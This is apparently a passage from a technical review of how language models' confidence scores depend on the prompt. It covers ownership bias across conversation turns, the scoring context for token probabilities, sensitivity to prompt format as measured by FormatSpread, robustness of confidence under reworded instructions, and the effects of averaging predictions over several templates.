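| Verbal rating | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.268 |

All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn rather than the user's, whichever method the researchers used. With P(True), the difference ranged from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. The commercial model GPT-5.2 did the same, with differences of 0.076 for P(True) and 0.222 for verbal ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". They point out that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect.

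The term "ownership" needs some qualification because the experimenters, not the models, supplied every answer letter, including three wrong ones for each question. The result shows the effect of a template that labels an answer as the model's own. At least for percentages and verbal ratings, the follow-up question also asked about "your answer" when the letter was in the model's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's. Some of the extra confidence could come from the word "your".

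An earlier experiment used answers that the model had chosen itself. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then answer the same question again. Before the second answer, the experimenters either left the first one visible or replaced it with "xx". Sometimes the second message also contained advice attributed to another model.

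When there was no advice, the second message gave the model no new evidence about the city. With the first answer hidden, average confidence in that choice differed by 0.001 from what the model's initial confidence would justify. With the answer visible, it was 0.21 too high. This supports the idea that seeing its own answer makes a model more confident in it. But the visible answer and the placeholder that replaced it both appeared in the model's turn, so the experiment tested whether seeing the answer matters, not whether it matters which speaker gave it.

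The model probably did more than copy the answer it was shown. In a second test, Kumaran and colleagues asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model moved away from the displayed answer in 74.5% of those cases, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own.

The difference between turns was largest for verbal ratings, which may measure something other than the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence and later decide whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. In all eight combinations of model and test, verbal ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token probabilities showed little or no such difference in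 seven of the eight. If a rating partly reflects willingness to stand by an answer, it could well rise when the answer appears in the model's own turn, but Kumaran did not vary the turn, so this explanation is untested.

### Putting the model's answer in the user's message

Based on their experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that developers copy the model's answer into a new user message with the question and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs one extra model run but no retraining. For percentages and verbal ratings, developers can use the model's written reply if log-probabilities are unavailable.

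Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for verbal ratings. The tuned models' ECE fell below that of the base models only for verbal ratings. With P(True), it was still about twice that of the base models.

The share of right answers in the test may exaggerate the benefit of moving the answer to the user's turn. Suppose a model gives every proposed answer a confidence of 0.45 when the answer is in the model's own turn and 0.30 when it is in the user's. Neither score helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but if a quarter of the answers are right, the move lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.05. If the developer then makes the same change for answers the model has chosen, and 70% of these are right, the ECE rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

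Real models are overconfident in many of their chosen answers, so lower confidence may help there too, but an experimenter would have to test this on the answers the model actually gives. The researchers found the same effect on three tests without listed options. The ECE of P(True) fell by an average of 0.142 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, 0.071 on TruthfulQA and 0.063 on a version of MMLU without options. These results make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to the four-option format. However, the paper does not report what share of the proposed answers were right, which readers would need to know to judge the remedy in ordinary use.

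The researchers report the ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, but not AUROC, which would measure whether the remedy also improves a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score improved with all three methods, but lower confidence alone could explain this, since three-quarters of the proposals were wrong.

The confidences also remained inconsistent with one another. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. With the answers in the model's turn, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Moving the answers to the user's turn lowered it to between 135% and 243%.

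### One answer scored in three contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, examined a more basic choice, the text that comes before an answer when an experimenter measures its token probability. They published the study in May and have since revised and retitled it. They wanted to compare token confidence with the confidence a model states as a number. Researchers often ask which of the two is better calibrated, but the comparison is unclear unless they also specify this scoring context.

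The main experiment tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations. Without seeing any options, each model gave its best guess in a few words and the probability that the guess was correct, for example "Trinidad and Tobago" and 0.90. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the judgement of whether the answer was right. They then placed the same answer after three different texts and measured the probabilities the model gave its tokens each time.

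| Context | User's message | Start of the reply, before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Question: Port of Spain is the capital of which country? Answer:" | Nothing |
| "Answer:" slot | "Question: Port of Spain is the capital of which country?" | "Answer:" |
| "Guess:" slot | An instruction to give only a short guess and its probability of being correct, then the question | "Guess:" |

The last context is the one in which the model produced the answer. All three used the chat template. The next table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

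| Measure | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, bare context | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, "Answer:" slot | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence, "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 |

The same answers therefore had an average confidence of 0.149 in one context and 0.732 in another. Token confidence was mostly too low in the bare context and too high in the "Guess:" slot. On the three datasets other than TruthfulQA, where average accuracy was 49%, token confidence in the bare context was below accuracy in 14 of 15 combinations.

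This changed the comparison with stated confidence. In the bare context, the ECEs of the two measures differed by 0.304 on average. Moving to the "Guess:" slot shifted that difference by nearly as much, an average of 0.287. The measure with the better ECE changed between contexts in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only reversals too large to be explained by sampling error. The AUROC comparison also reversed in eight combinations. Researchers studying the same model, questions and answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which kind of confidence to trust, depending on the context they used.

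The effect also appeared in four larger models, including the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Their average shift in the ECE comparison was between 0.306 and 0.359.

### Why this is more than a change of scale

The AUROC results show that the rise in average confidence was not just a harmless change of scale. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, which a change of scale leaves intact.

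Kim and Kang found that token confidence had a higher AUROC in the "Guess:" slot than in the bare context in all 20 combinations. This means that right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones more often in the "Guess:" slot. No single rescaling of the bare-context scores could have produced that improvement.

A further test confirms this. The researchers adjusted the confidences in each context separately with isotonic regression, which matches them to observed accuracy without reversing their order. The Brier score was still lower in the "Guess:" slot (0.170) than in the bare context (0.196).

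### The instruction mattered more than where the answer began

The bare context and the "Guess:" slot differ in several ways. To separate these differences, Kim and Kang combined four user messages with two ways of beginning the reply and scored the same answers in all eight contexts. The table gives the AUROC, with mean token confidence in brackets.

| User's message | Reply begins "Answer:" | Reply begins "Guess:" |
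|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 (0.185) | 0.611 (0.229) |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 (0.562) | 0.719 (0.582) |
| The full instruction without its request for a probability | 0.742 (0.608) | 0.759 (0.663) |
| Full instruction | 0.709 (0.612) | 0.757 (0.732) |

Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.568 to 0.549. Adding the instruction to give only a short guess then raised it to 0.722. The instruction also shifted the ECE comparison by 0.175 on average, whereas moving "Answer:" shifted it by 0.031.

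The reply's opening word mattered when the message contained only the question, but hardly at all once the instruction was included. When the reply began with "Guess:", asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking but raised average confidence from 0.663 to 0.732. Researchers who compare stated and token confidence may therefore change the token confidence by asking the model to state its confidence.

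The effect of changing one part of the prompt depends on the other parts, so these figures are not separate shares of the total effect. The short-guess instruction added 0.173 to the AUROC when the reply began with "Answer:" and 0.109 when it began with "Guess:". Kim and Kang therefore report each figure as the effect of one edit made in a particular order.

The instruction probably has this effect because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence. It might begin its answer to the Port of Spain question with "Port of Spain is the capital of", so "Trinidad" has a low probability as the first word, however sure the model is of the country. He and colleagues drew the same distinction between choosing an answer and choosing a format for lettered options. If the model is more likely to use a full sentence for some questions than for others, the low probabilities will also rank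 the answers in the wrong order. An instruction to give only a short guess removes much of that variation.

Results with lettered options fit this explanation. With these questions, even the prompt that didn't ask for confidence told the model to give only a letter. For four of the five models, the ECE comparison shifted by an average of 0.057 or less on both datasets that offered options, and the measure with the better AUROC never changed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the ECE comparison shifted by 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ, a set of science questions. A lettered format therefore reduces the problem for most of these models but does not always prevent it.

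Another part of the rise in confidence comes from how the answers were chosen. The models produced them in the "Guess:" slot by taking the most probable token at each step, which favours answers with a high probability in that context. Kim and Kang also tested answers that the same models had given when told only to make a short guess. The average confidence of these answers rose from 0.157 in the bare context to 0.545 in the "Guess:" slot, compared with a rise from 0.149 to 0.732 for the original answers. Most of the increase therefore appears even for answers that came from a different prompt.

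### The weaker effect in base models

Kim and Kang repeated the main comparison with the base versions of the five models. The effect was smaller and less consistent.

| Result of moving from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in the ECE comparison | 0.287 | 0.140 |
| Average shift in the AUROC comparison | 0.189 | 0.137 |
| Combinations in which the AUROC of token confidence rose | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

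In base models, the "Guess:" slot improved the ranking about as often as it worsened it. This suggests that the consistent improvement depends on instruction tuning, which makes sense if the main cause is a model's tendency to reply in sentences unless instructed otherwise.

But the comparison has a serious weakness. Base models often did not follow the requested layout, and the researchers had to drop those replies. This left 93% and 97% of the questions for the two Qwen models, but only 37% for Mistral, 16% for Llama and 12% for Ministral, and the remaining questions may not be typical. The researchers also used the Qwen base models' chat template, while the other three models received plain text. The weaker effect could therefore come from the lack of tuning, the lack of a template in three models or the loss of so many questions.

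### What each study can attribute to the template

Both studies find that a model's confidence in the same answer changes with the surrounding text, but they held different things fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, with and without the template | Tuned model and questions | Template and opening instruction |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, two speakers | Tuned model, template and proposed answer | Speaker of the answer and some wording |
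| Kim and Kang, three contexts | Tuned model, template, answer, its correctness and its stated confidence | Instruction and start of the reply |

Only the first comparison estimates the effect of adding a template, an increase in ECE of about 0.03. Kim and Kang used the template in every context for the tuned models, so its presence cannot explain their much larger effects. Their results show that the wording of an instruction can have a large effect, so the change of wording in the first comparison may have contributed to the increase. In a lettered format like the one on MMLU, the context usually shifted Kim and Kang's ECE comparison by less than 0.06, but a shift within that range could still account for an effect of 0.03.

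The template's effect was also less consistent when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence directly. Adding the template raised the average ECE of P(True) from 0.272 to 0.288, but lowered it for three of the six models (Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models). This evidence is too mixed to show that templates harm calibration in general. The difference between the two speakers is better supported because it had the same direction in every model.

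Kim and Kang also tested whether models are more confident in their own answers when the position stays the same. They supplied different answers after "Guess:" without telling the model who had written them. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Its own answer may have been more plausible to it. This difference is much smaller than the average differences of 0.158 to 0.268 between the two speakers in the other study, where the answer was the same. The speaker label and the accompanying wording are therefore the main candidates for explaining the larger effect.

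The context in which a model's answer is scored also includes the rest of the conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer trivia questions, then challenged each answer in a follow-up message that suggested a plausible wrong alternative.

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
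| Token confidence | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Token confidence had better ECE and AUROC than stated confidence before the challenge, but worse afterwards. Unlike Kim and Kang, Tran let the answers change, so the table mixes new scores for old answers with scores for new ones. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. The lower ECE of stated confidence is not much of an improvement, because its average fell from 0.28 to 0.10 and remained far below accuracy. The measures also disagreed in other models, but not in the same pattern.

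### Choosing a context

None of these experiments shows that one context is the correct one. In any context, a token probability is the probability that a certain text follows another. Both 0.149 in Kim and Kang's bare context and 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot are accurate readings of what the model computes. They are estimates of correctness only when an experimenter uses them that way, and the ECE measures how well that use works for a given set of answers. A context that gives a low ECE when a quarter of the answers are right may give a high one when most of them are.

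Kim and Kang therefore recommend choosing the context by how the score will be used. If a system decides whether to show a model's own answer, they advise reading the token probability in the prompt that produced the answer. Their second set of answers supports this, with an AUROC for token confidence of 0.775 in the prompt that had asked for a short guess, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.573 in the bare context. If the system checks answers from elsewhere, its developers should calibrate the score on answers from the same source.

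A cut-off or correction fitted in one context should not be reused in another. When Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression in the "Guess:" slot and applied it to scores from the bare context, the Brier score was 0.124 worse than with a correction fitted in the bare context. When they applied the bare-context correction to scores from the "Guess:" slot, it was 0.149 worse than with one fitted in that slot.

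## One task in many formats, and averaging over them

Kim and Kang found that the instruction around an answer can greatly change its token confidence. Much smaller edits, such as an extra space or a missing colon, can also change what a model answers. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that measures how much accuracy depends on such details. Other researchers dispute how much of that dependence comes from the models themselves. The dispute matters for confidence because experimenters often calculate it from the same probabilities they use to score answers.

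### How FormatSpread writes and searches formats

FormatSpread treats a format as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The program varies the separators, the capitals, the spacing between fields and the style of any option list. It never changes the words of the descriptors, so Sclar and colleagues regard all the formats it derives from one original as equivalent. The Port of Spain question could appear like this:

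```
Question: Port of Spain is the capital of which country?
Options: (A) Barbados (B) Jamaica (C) Trinidad and Tobago (D) Saint Lucia
Answer:
```

or like this:

```
QUESTION - Port of Spain is the capital of which country?
OPTIONS - [I] Barbados [II] Jamaica [III] Trinidad and Tobago [IV] Saint Lucia
ANSWER -
```

If the instructions mention the option letters, the program changes them there too. The researchers kept the same demonstrations in the same order for each task, so that only the format varied.

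The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Measuring it exactly would mean running every format on every example, which for 320 formats and 2,500 examples takes 800,000 runs. FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling instead, a method for finding the best of many choices with few trials. For each format *i*, the program counts the examples tested, *N*ᵢ, and the right answers, *S*ᵢ. It then draws a plausible accuracy at random from

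$$\theta_i\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha_i+S_i,\;\beta_i+N_i-S_i)$$

The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and narrows as the counts grow. Its starting values, αᵢ and βᵢ, come from the accuracy of the original format. The program draws a value from each format's distribution, tests the format with the highest value on a small batch of new examples, updates the counts and repeats. A format with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws the highest value by chance and gets tested, while a format with many mediocre results seldom does.

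Half of the runs are used to find the best format and the other half to find the worst. In the search for the worst, the format with the lowest draw is picked each time, and the counts from the first search are carried over. With 40,000 runs, 5% of the full number in the example above, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true spread.

### The range of accuracy

The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For most results, they counted a model as right if it gave the correct answer the highest probability among the valid options, a method they call probability ranking.

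With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points across models and numbers of demonstrations. Several tasks had spreads above 70 points. The spread persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. A search of 320 formats on two of the models gave a median spread much higher than 7.5 points for Llama 2 70B but slightly lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

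| Model | Scoring | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, one demonstration | Probability ranking | 17.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Exact match with the start of the reply | 6.4 | 56.2 |

A spread can only grow as a search covers more formats, and some of it is chance because each accuracy is estimated from a limited number of examples. But chance does not explain the largest differences. The table below gives accuracy in percent for some of the paper's most striking cases, each from a different task.

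| Single change to the format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3 | 82.6 |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6 | 63.8 |
| Label two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8 | 61.6 |
| Write "comment" and "answer" in small letters instead of capitals | 61.4 | 71.4 |

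Most changes did far less. About 11% of single changes moved accuracy by five points or more under probability ranking.

An accuracy of 4.3% is far below the roughly 25% that guessing would give on this four-class task if the classes were equally common. The format must have pushed the model towards the wrong labels, much as the order of the demonstrations pushed GPT-3.

No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on Llama 2 7B, it also did so on Llama 2 13B in only 57% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the format could therefore reverse comparisons between models. In 14% of cases, Llama 2 13B beat Llama 2 70B by at least two points with one format and lost to it by at least two points with another.

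The results also suggest that improving a format one step at a time is unlikely to work. Over two single changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, the same share we would expect if the three accuracies were in random order.

### Sensitivity in the model or in the scoring

*State of What Art?* found that rewording the instructions causes a similar problem to changing the punctuation. Across 20 models and 39 tasks, different instruction templates gave very different accuracies and different model rankings.

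Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They wrote 12 prompt templates that differed in instruction wording, option labels and requested reply format. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method compared the likelihoods of the options on multiple-choice benchmarks and used fixed rules to extract answers on most of the others. The new method used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

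The difference was large for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged accuracies, but 12 values that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

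The next table shows how well the models' ranking under one template agreed with their ranking under another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The MATH row covers seven models, and the other rows cover the same four open-weight models under both methods. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Agreement, conventional scoring | Agreement, judge | Questions always right or always wrong |
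|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The MATH row also supports the argument. Its conventional scoring rules recognise equivalent expressions, and their results were as stable as the judge's. A scoring rule can therefore be reliable without being a language model if it can recognise a right answer in an unexpected form, unlike the program in the 2026 audit that read "Because" as the letter B.

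The human check also found that some sensitivity remains. Across all six benchmarks, models answered 27% of questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's answers to 7 of the 50 sampled questions changed between right and wrong, but its accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses cancelled out. These counts may understate how often answers change, because a model that gives two different wrong answers to a question counts as consistent.

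The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues tested newer, instruction-tuned models with reworded instructions, and did not repeat the punctuation changes that Sclar and colleagues tested. FormatSpread's prompts contained demonstrations, which show a model how an answer should begin. A chat model that starts its replies with a sentence gives the option letters little probability, so likelihood scoring is more likely to misidentify its answer.

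Sclar and colleagues' results confirm that the scoring method matters. When they required an exact match with the start of the reply, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Models often gave no valid answer, and for the Falcon models, the correlation between a format's accuracy and its share of valid answers was above 0.9. In one task, the format without colons beat the one with colons by 78 points under probability ranking but lost to it by 28 points under exact matching. If both comparisons used the same model, the scoring method determined which format looked better.

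In a later paper, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues tested 132,000 prompt variants and still report that performance is highly sensitive to single words. They also find that performance varies less for prompts with a higher average. This may be partly because accuracy near 100% has little room to vary.

### Why a judge cannot repair the confidence

If Hua and colleagues are right, researchers can remove much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt format by scoring replies more carefully. This works for accuracy because the correct answer is in the text of the reply, but it can't fix a confidence already read from the probabilities of the option letters.

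In the invented example below, a judge marks the same model's replies under two templates. The second template leads the model to begin with a sentence instead of an answer letter, so the letters get small probabilities that poorly predict the answer it eventually writes.

| Template | Accuracy according to the judge | Average renormalised probability of the chosen letter | Smallest possible ECE |
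|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a letter only | 90% | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Asks for an answer in a sentence | 90% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The two templates give matching accuracies but different ECEs, so the choice of template affects calibration even when it doesn't change accuracy. An effect that is only a scoring artefact when measuring accuracy becomes a real error when token probabilities are used as confidence, because a program that acts on the 0.45 will send good answers for checking.

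Fixing this problem requires measuring confidence differently. An experimenter can force the model to choose a letter and use that choice as the answer, or sample replies and merge them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Confidence measured from the merged replies does not depend on how a reply begins, but a new template can still change it by changing the answers.

### Confidence in the same answer under ten instructions

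In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence stays the same when the prompt is reworded. They gave 11 models open-ended questions from four datasets, each with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", without changing the question itself.

For each question they kept only the instructions that led to the same answer, in meaning, as the default instruction. They then calculated the standard deviation of the model's confidence over those instructions. Their robustness score is

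$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}_i$$

where SDᵢ is the standard deviation for question *i*. A score of 1 means that the confidence never changed. The table gives averages over the models for four of the ten methods they tested, on SciQ (school science) and PopQA (facts about people and things, many of them obscure).

| Method | Robustness, SciQ | Robustness, PopQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, PopQA |
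|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| P(IK), a classifier that reads the model's internal state after the question | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

These scores are averages over questions, so even a high score can include large swings on a few of them. A robustness of 0.95 could mean that the confidence varies by about 0.05 on every question, or that it is constant on nine questions in ten and flips between 0 and 1 on the tenth.

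Changing the instruction can flip a model's confidence between 0 and 1 on the same question. When asked which electrode is the site of oxidation, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "anode" under all ten instructions. Its P(True) for that answer was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five, while its stated confidence was 0.95 every time. On a question about titanium, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model stated a confidence of 1 under five instructions and 0 under five. Xia and colleagues present both examples as case studies, which show how bad the problem can be but not how common it is.

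The robustness score also leaves out every instruction that changed the answer. On SciQ, 86% of instructions led to the default answer, but on PopQA only 64% did. For a user, a different answer is a bigger change than a 0.05 shift in confidence.

A robust confidence measure can still be a poor one, since a method that returned 0.8 for every answer would be perfectly robust. On PopQA, stated confidence was among the most robust measures but had the worst ECE in the table. Across models and methods, more robust measures tended to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (the rank correlation between robustness and AUROC was −0.33).

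One reason is that some methods' confidence scores barely depend on the answer. P(IK) uses only the question, so every answer to a question gets the same confidence. Stated confidence doesn't depend much more on the answer. When Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to a question, stated confidence differed by only about 0.06 more between two answers with different meanings than between two with the same meaning. The corresponding figure for P(True) was 0.23.

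The researchers also tested seven wordings of the request for a confidence, rather than of the request for an answer. Three asked for a probability on a scale up to 1, 10 or 100%, two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked the model to choose a phrase such as "highly likely". Average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, so the typical standard deviation rose from 0.014 to 0.087.

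Some of that increase comes from converting phrases to numbers. The highest phrase, "almost certain", counted as 0.95, so a model could not express a confidence of 1.0 in words. But the conversion was the same for all models, and confidence was still less consistent in smaller ones, particularly when they had to choose a phrase from a lettered list.

### Two wordings of one request in commercial models

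*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports a smaller comparison of two prompts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's current version dates the experiments to August 2026. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence in the answer, and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score, both between 0 and 1. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores on 100 factual questions.

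| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Kale concludes that the confidence scores are reasonably stable. The correlations show that questions with high confidence under one wording usually had high confidence under the other. With 100 questions, a measured correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.78 to 0.90.

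Confidences can be perfectly correlated without being equal, however. Suppose one wording gives confidences of 0.90 on easy questions and 0.70 on hard ones, and the other gives 0.70 and 0.50. The correlation is perfect, but if the model is right on 90% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, the first wording has an ECE of zero and the second has an ECE of 0.20. The average difference between the two confidences for each question would have been more informative.

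The check also lacks a baseline. Ok and colleagues repeated questions to commercial models and found that the answers can change even when the prompt is the same. Unless the first wording is also repeated, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the change of wording.

Kale's other results suggest that calibration can change even when agreement between wordings barely does. Web search hardly altered the correlations, but the reported ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale attributes the increase to overconfidence. That can only be part of the explanation, because GPT-5 answered 90.7% of the questions correctly with search and Claude 86.8%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.09 and 0.13 to their ECE.

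### Averaging three templates

If no single template deserves more trust than the others, an experimenter can run several and average the results. Suppose three templates give an option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The arithmetic mean is

$$\bar p=\frac{0.95+0.90+0.40}{3}=0.75$$

The geometric mean multiplies the probabilities and takes the cube root. The experimenter has to do this for every option and then rescale. With two options, the other one has 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60:

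$$\tilde p=\frac{(0.95\times0.90\times0.40)^{1/3}}{(0.95\times0.90\times0.40)^{1/3}+(0.05\times0.10\times0.60)^{1/3}}=\frac{0.699}{0.699+0.144}\approx0.83$$

For two options, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. The result is higher here because log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, putting 0.95 further from 0.5 than it is in plain probabilities.

The same stretching makes the geometric mean sensitive to a single extreme template. If the third template gave 0.001 instead of 0.40, the arithmetic mean would fall to 0.62 and the option would still be chosen. The geometric mean would fall to 0.36 and the option would not be chosen, even though two of the three templates gave it a high probability.

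The experimenter also has to decide whether to renormalise before or after averaging. Suppose the two labels together hold 0.90 of the total probability under the first template, 0.80 under the second and only 0.01 under the third. Renormalising each template first weights all three equally and produces the 0.75 above. Averaging the raw probabilities and then renormalising gives 0.92, because the third template contributes almost nothing. Averaging first makes more sense if the third template fails to make the task clear, since a ratio between tiny probabilities may be noise, but less sense if that template merely makes a longer reply more likely.

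### When averaging helps and when it hurts

As with option orders, averaging over templates usually lowers confidence. This helps if the model is overconfident with each template, but if it is already calibrated with each one, the averaged prediction is underconfident.

To see why, let *Y* be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let *p*ₜ be the probability of "Positive" under template *t*. If every template is calibrated, the covariance between *Y* and *p*ₜ equals the variance of *p*ₜ. For the average over *T* templates, it follows that

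$$\text{Cov}(Y,\bar p)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Var}(p_t)\;\ge\;\text{Var}(\bar p)$$

The variance of an average cannot exceed the average of the variances, and the two are equal only if the templates always agree. The slope of the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the averaged probability is their covariance divided by Var(*p̄*). A calibrated predictor has a slope of 1, but here the slope is above 1 if the templates ever disagree, so the predicted outcome rate changes by more than the averaged probability does.

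For example, in a hypothetical test of 100 reviews, half of them positive, two templates each classify 80 reviews correctly, and their errors are independent within each class. They agree on 68 reviews and are right on 64 of those, or 94%. They disagree on the other 32, where their predictions cancel out when averaged, giving a confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 50%.

| Confidence of each template | ECE of each template | Averaged confidence where they agree | Share right where they agree | ECE of the average |
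|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (calibrated) | 0 | 0.80 | 94% | 0.10 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.15 | 0.95 | 94% | 0.01 |

In the first row, both templates are calibrated but their average is underconfident. When two independent sources each give 0.80, their agreement is evidence for a higher probability, but the average stays at 0.80. In the second row, each template's overconfidence happens to offset this underconfidence almost exactly.

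Switching to the geometric mean would not help, because it would not change the result in either row. A temperature of 0.5 would correct the first row by raising 0.80 to 0.94 and leaving 0.50 unchanged. To choose that temperature, the experimenter needs questions with known answers and must fit it to the average rather than to the separate templates.

Averaging improves the ranking in both cases. The AUROC for telling positive reviews from negative ones rises from 0.80 for one template to 0.90 for the average, because the average separates the reviews on which the templates agree from those on which they disagree. Accuracy stays at 80%.

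Real templates run on the same model, so they share many of its errors. If two templates led to the same errors with the same confidence, averaging them would change nothing. The effect of averaging real templates should therefore lie between no change and the figures in the table.

Khan and colleagues' results with option orders fit the overconfident case, since averaging sharply lowered the ECE of models that had been too confident.

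### A preference that every template shares

An average cannot remove an error that all its members make. In the formula from the sentiment examples, the log-odds of "Positive" are the evidence *e*(*x*) plus a shift. With several templates, the shift can be split into a part *b* that they share and a part *u*ₜ that belongs to template *t*. Averaging the log-odds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(e(x)+b+u_t\bigr)=e(x)+b+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t$$

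If the separate parts are positive as often as negative, their average shrinks towards zero as the number of templates *T* grows, but the shared part *b* stays the same size.

Suppose a mildly negative review has *e*(*x*) = −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38 for "Positive". Three templates have shifts of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, so the shared part is 1.0. Their average log-odds are 0.5, which raises the probability of "Positive" to 0.62 and makes the predicted label wrong. Averaging over a hundred more templates with the same average shift would give the same answer, and an experimenter who took that stability for accuracy would be misled.

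Templates are likely to share a preference for one label when they keep the same label words or demonstrations. FormatSpread's formats keep both, except for changes to option letters, so averaging over them would leave majority label bias in place. Averaging over option orders, by contrast, evens out a preference for one letter.

The experimenter can remove more of the preference by estimating a label prior for each template and dividing it out before averaging, for example with Batch Calibration. This removes *b* and *u*ₜ together if the usual assumption about class frequencies holds. It does not recover evidence a poor template failed to elicit from the model.

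### Choosing the templates and paying for them

A template ensemble is a predictor that averages over templates. Seleznyov and colleagues list template ensembles beside Batch Calibration as a way to make a model's performance more stable. They note that earlier work evaluated such methods in isolation, which makes them hard to compare. Stability between formats is a different goal from calibration, because an ensemble could return nearly the same confidence for any choice of templates and still be overconfident.

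Each added template takes more compute, because the model has to process every question again. The figures below are for a test of 1,000 questions.

| Procedure | Model runs |
|---|---|
| One template | 1,000 |
| Five templates | 5,000 |
| Five templates, each with four option orders | 20,000 |

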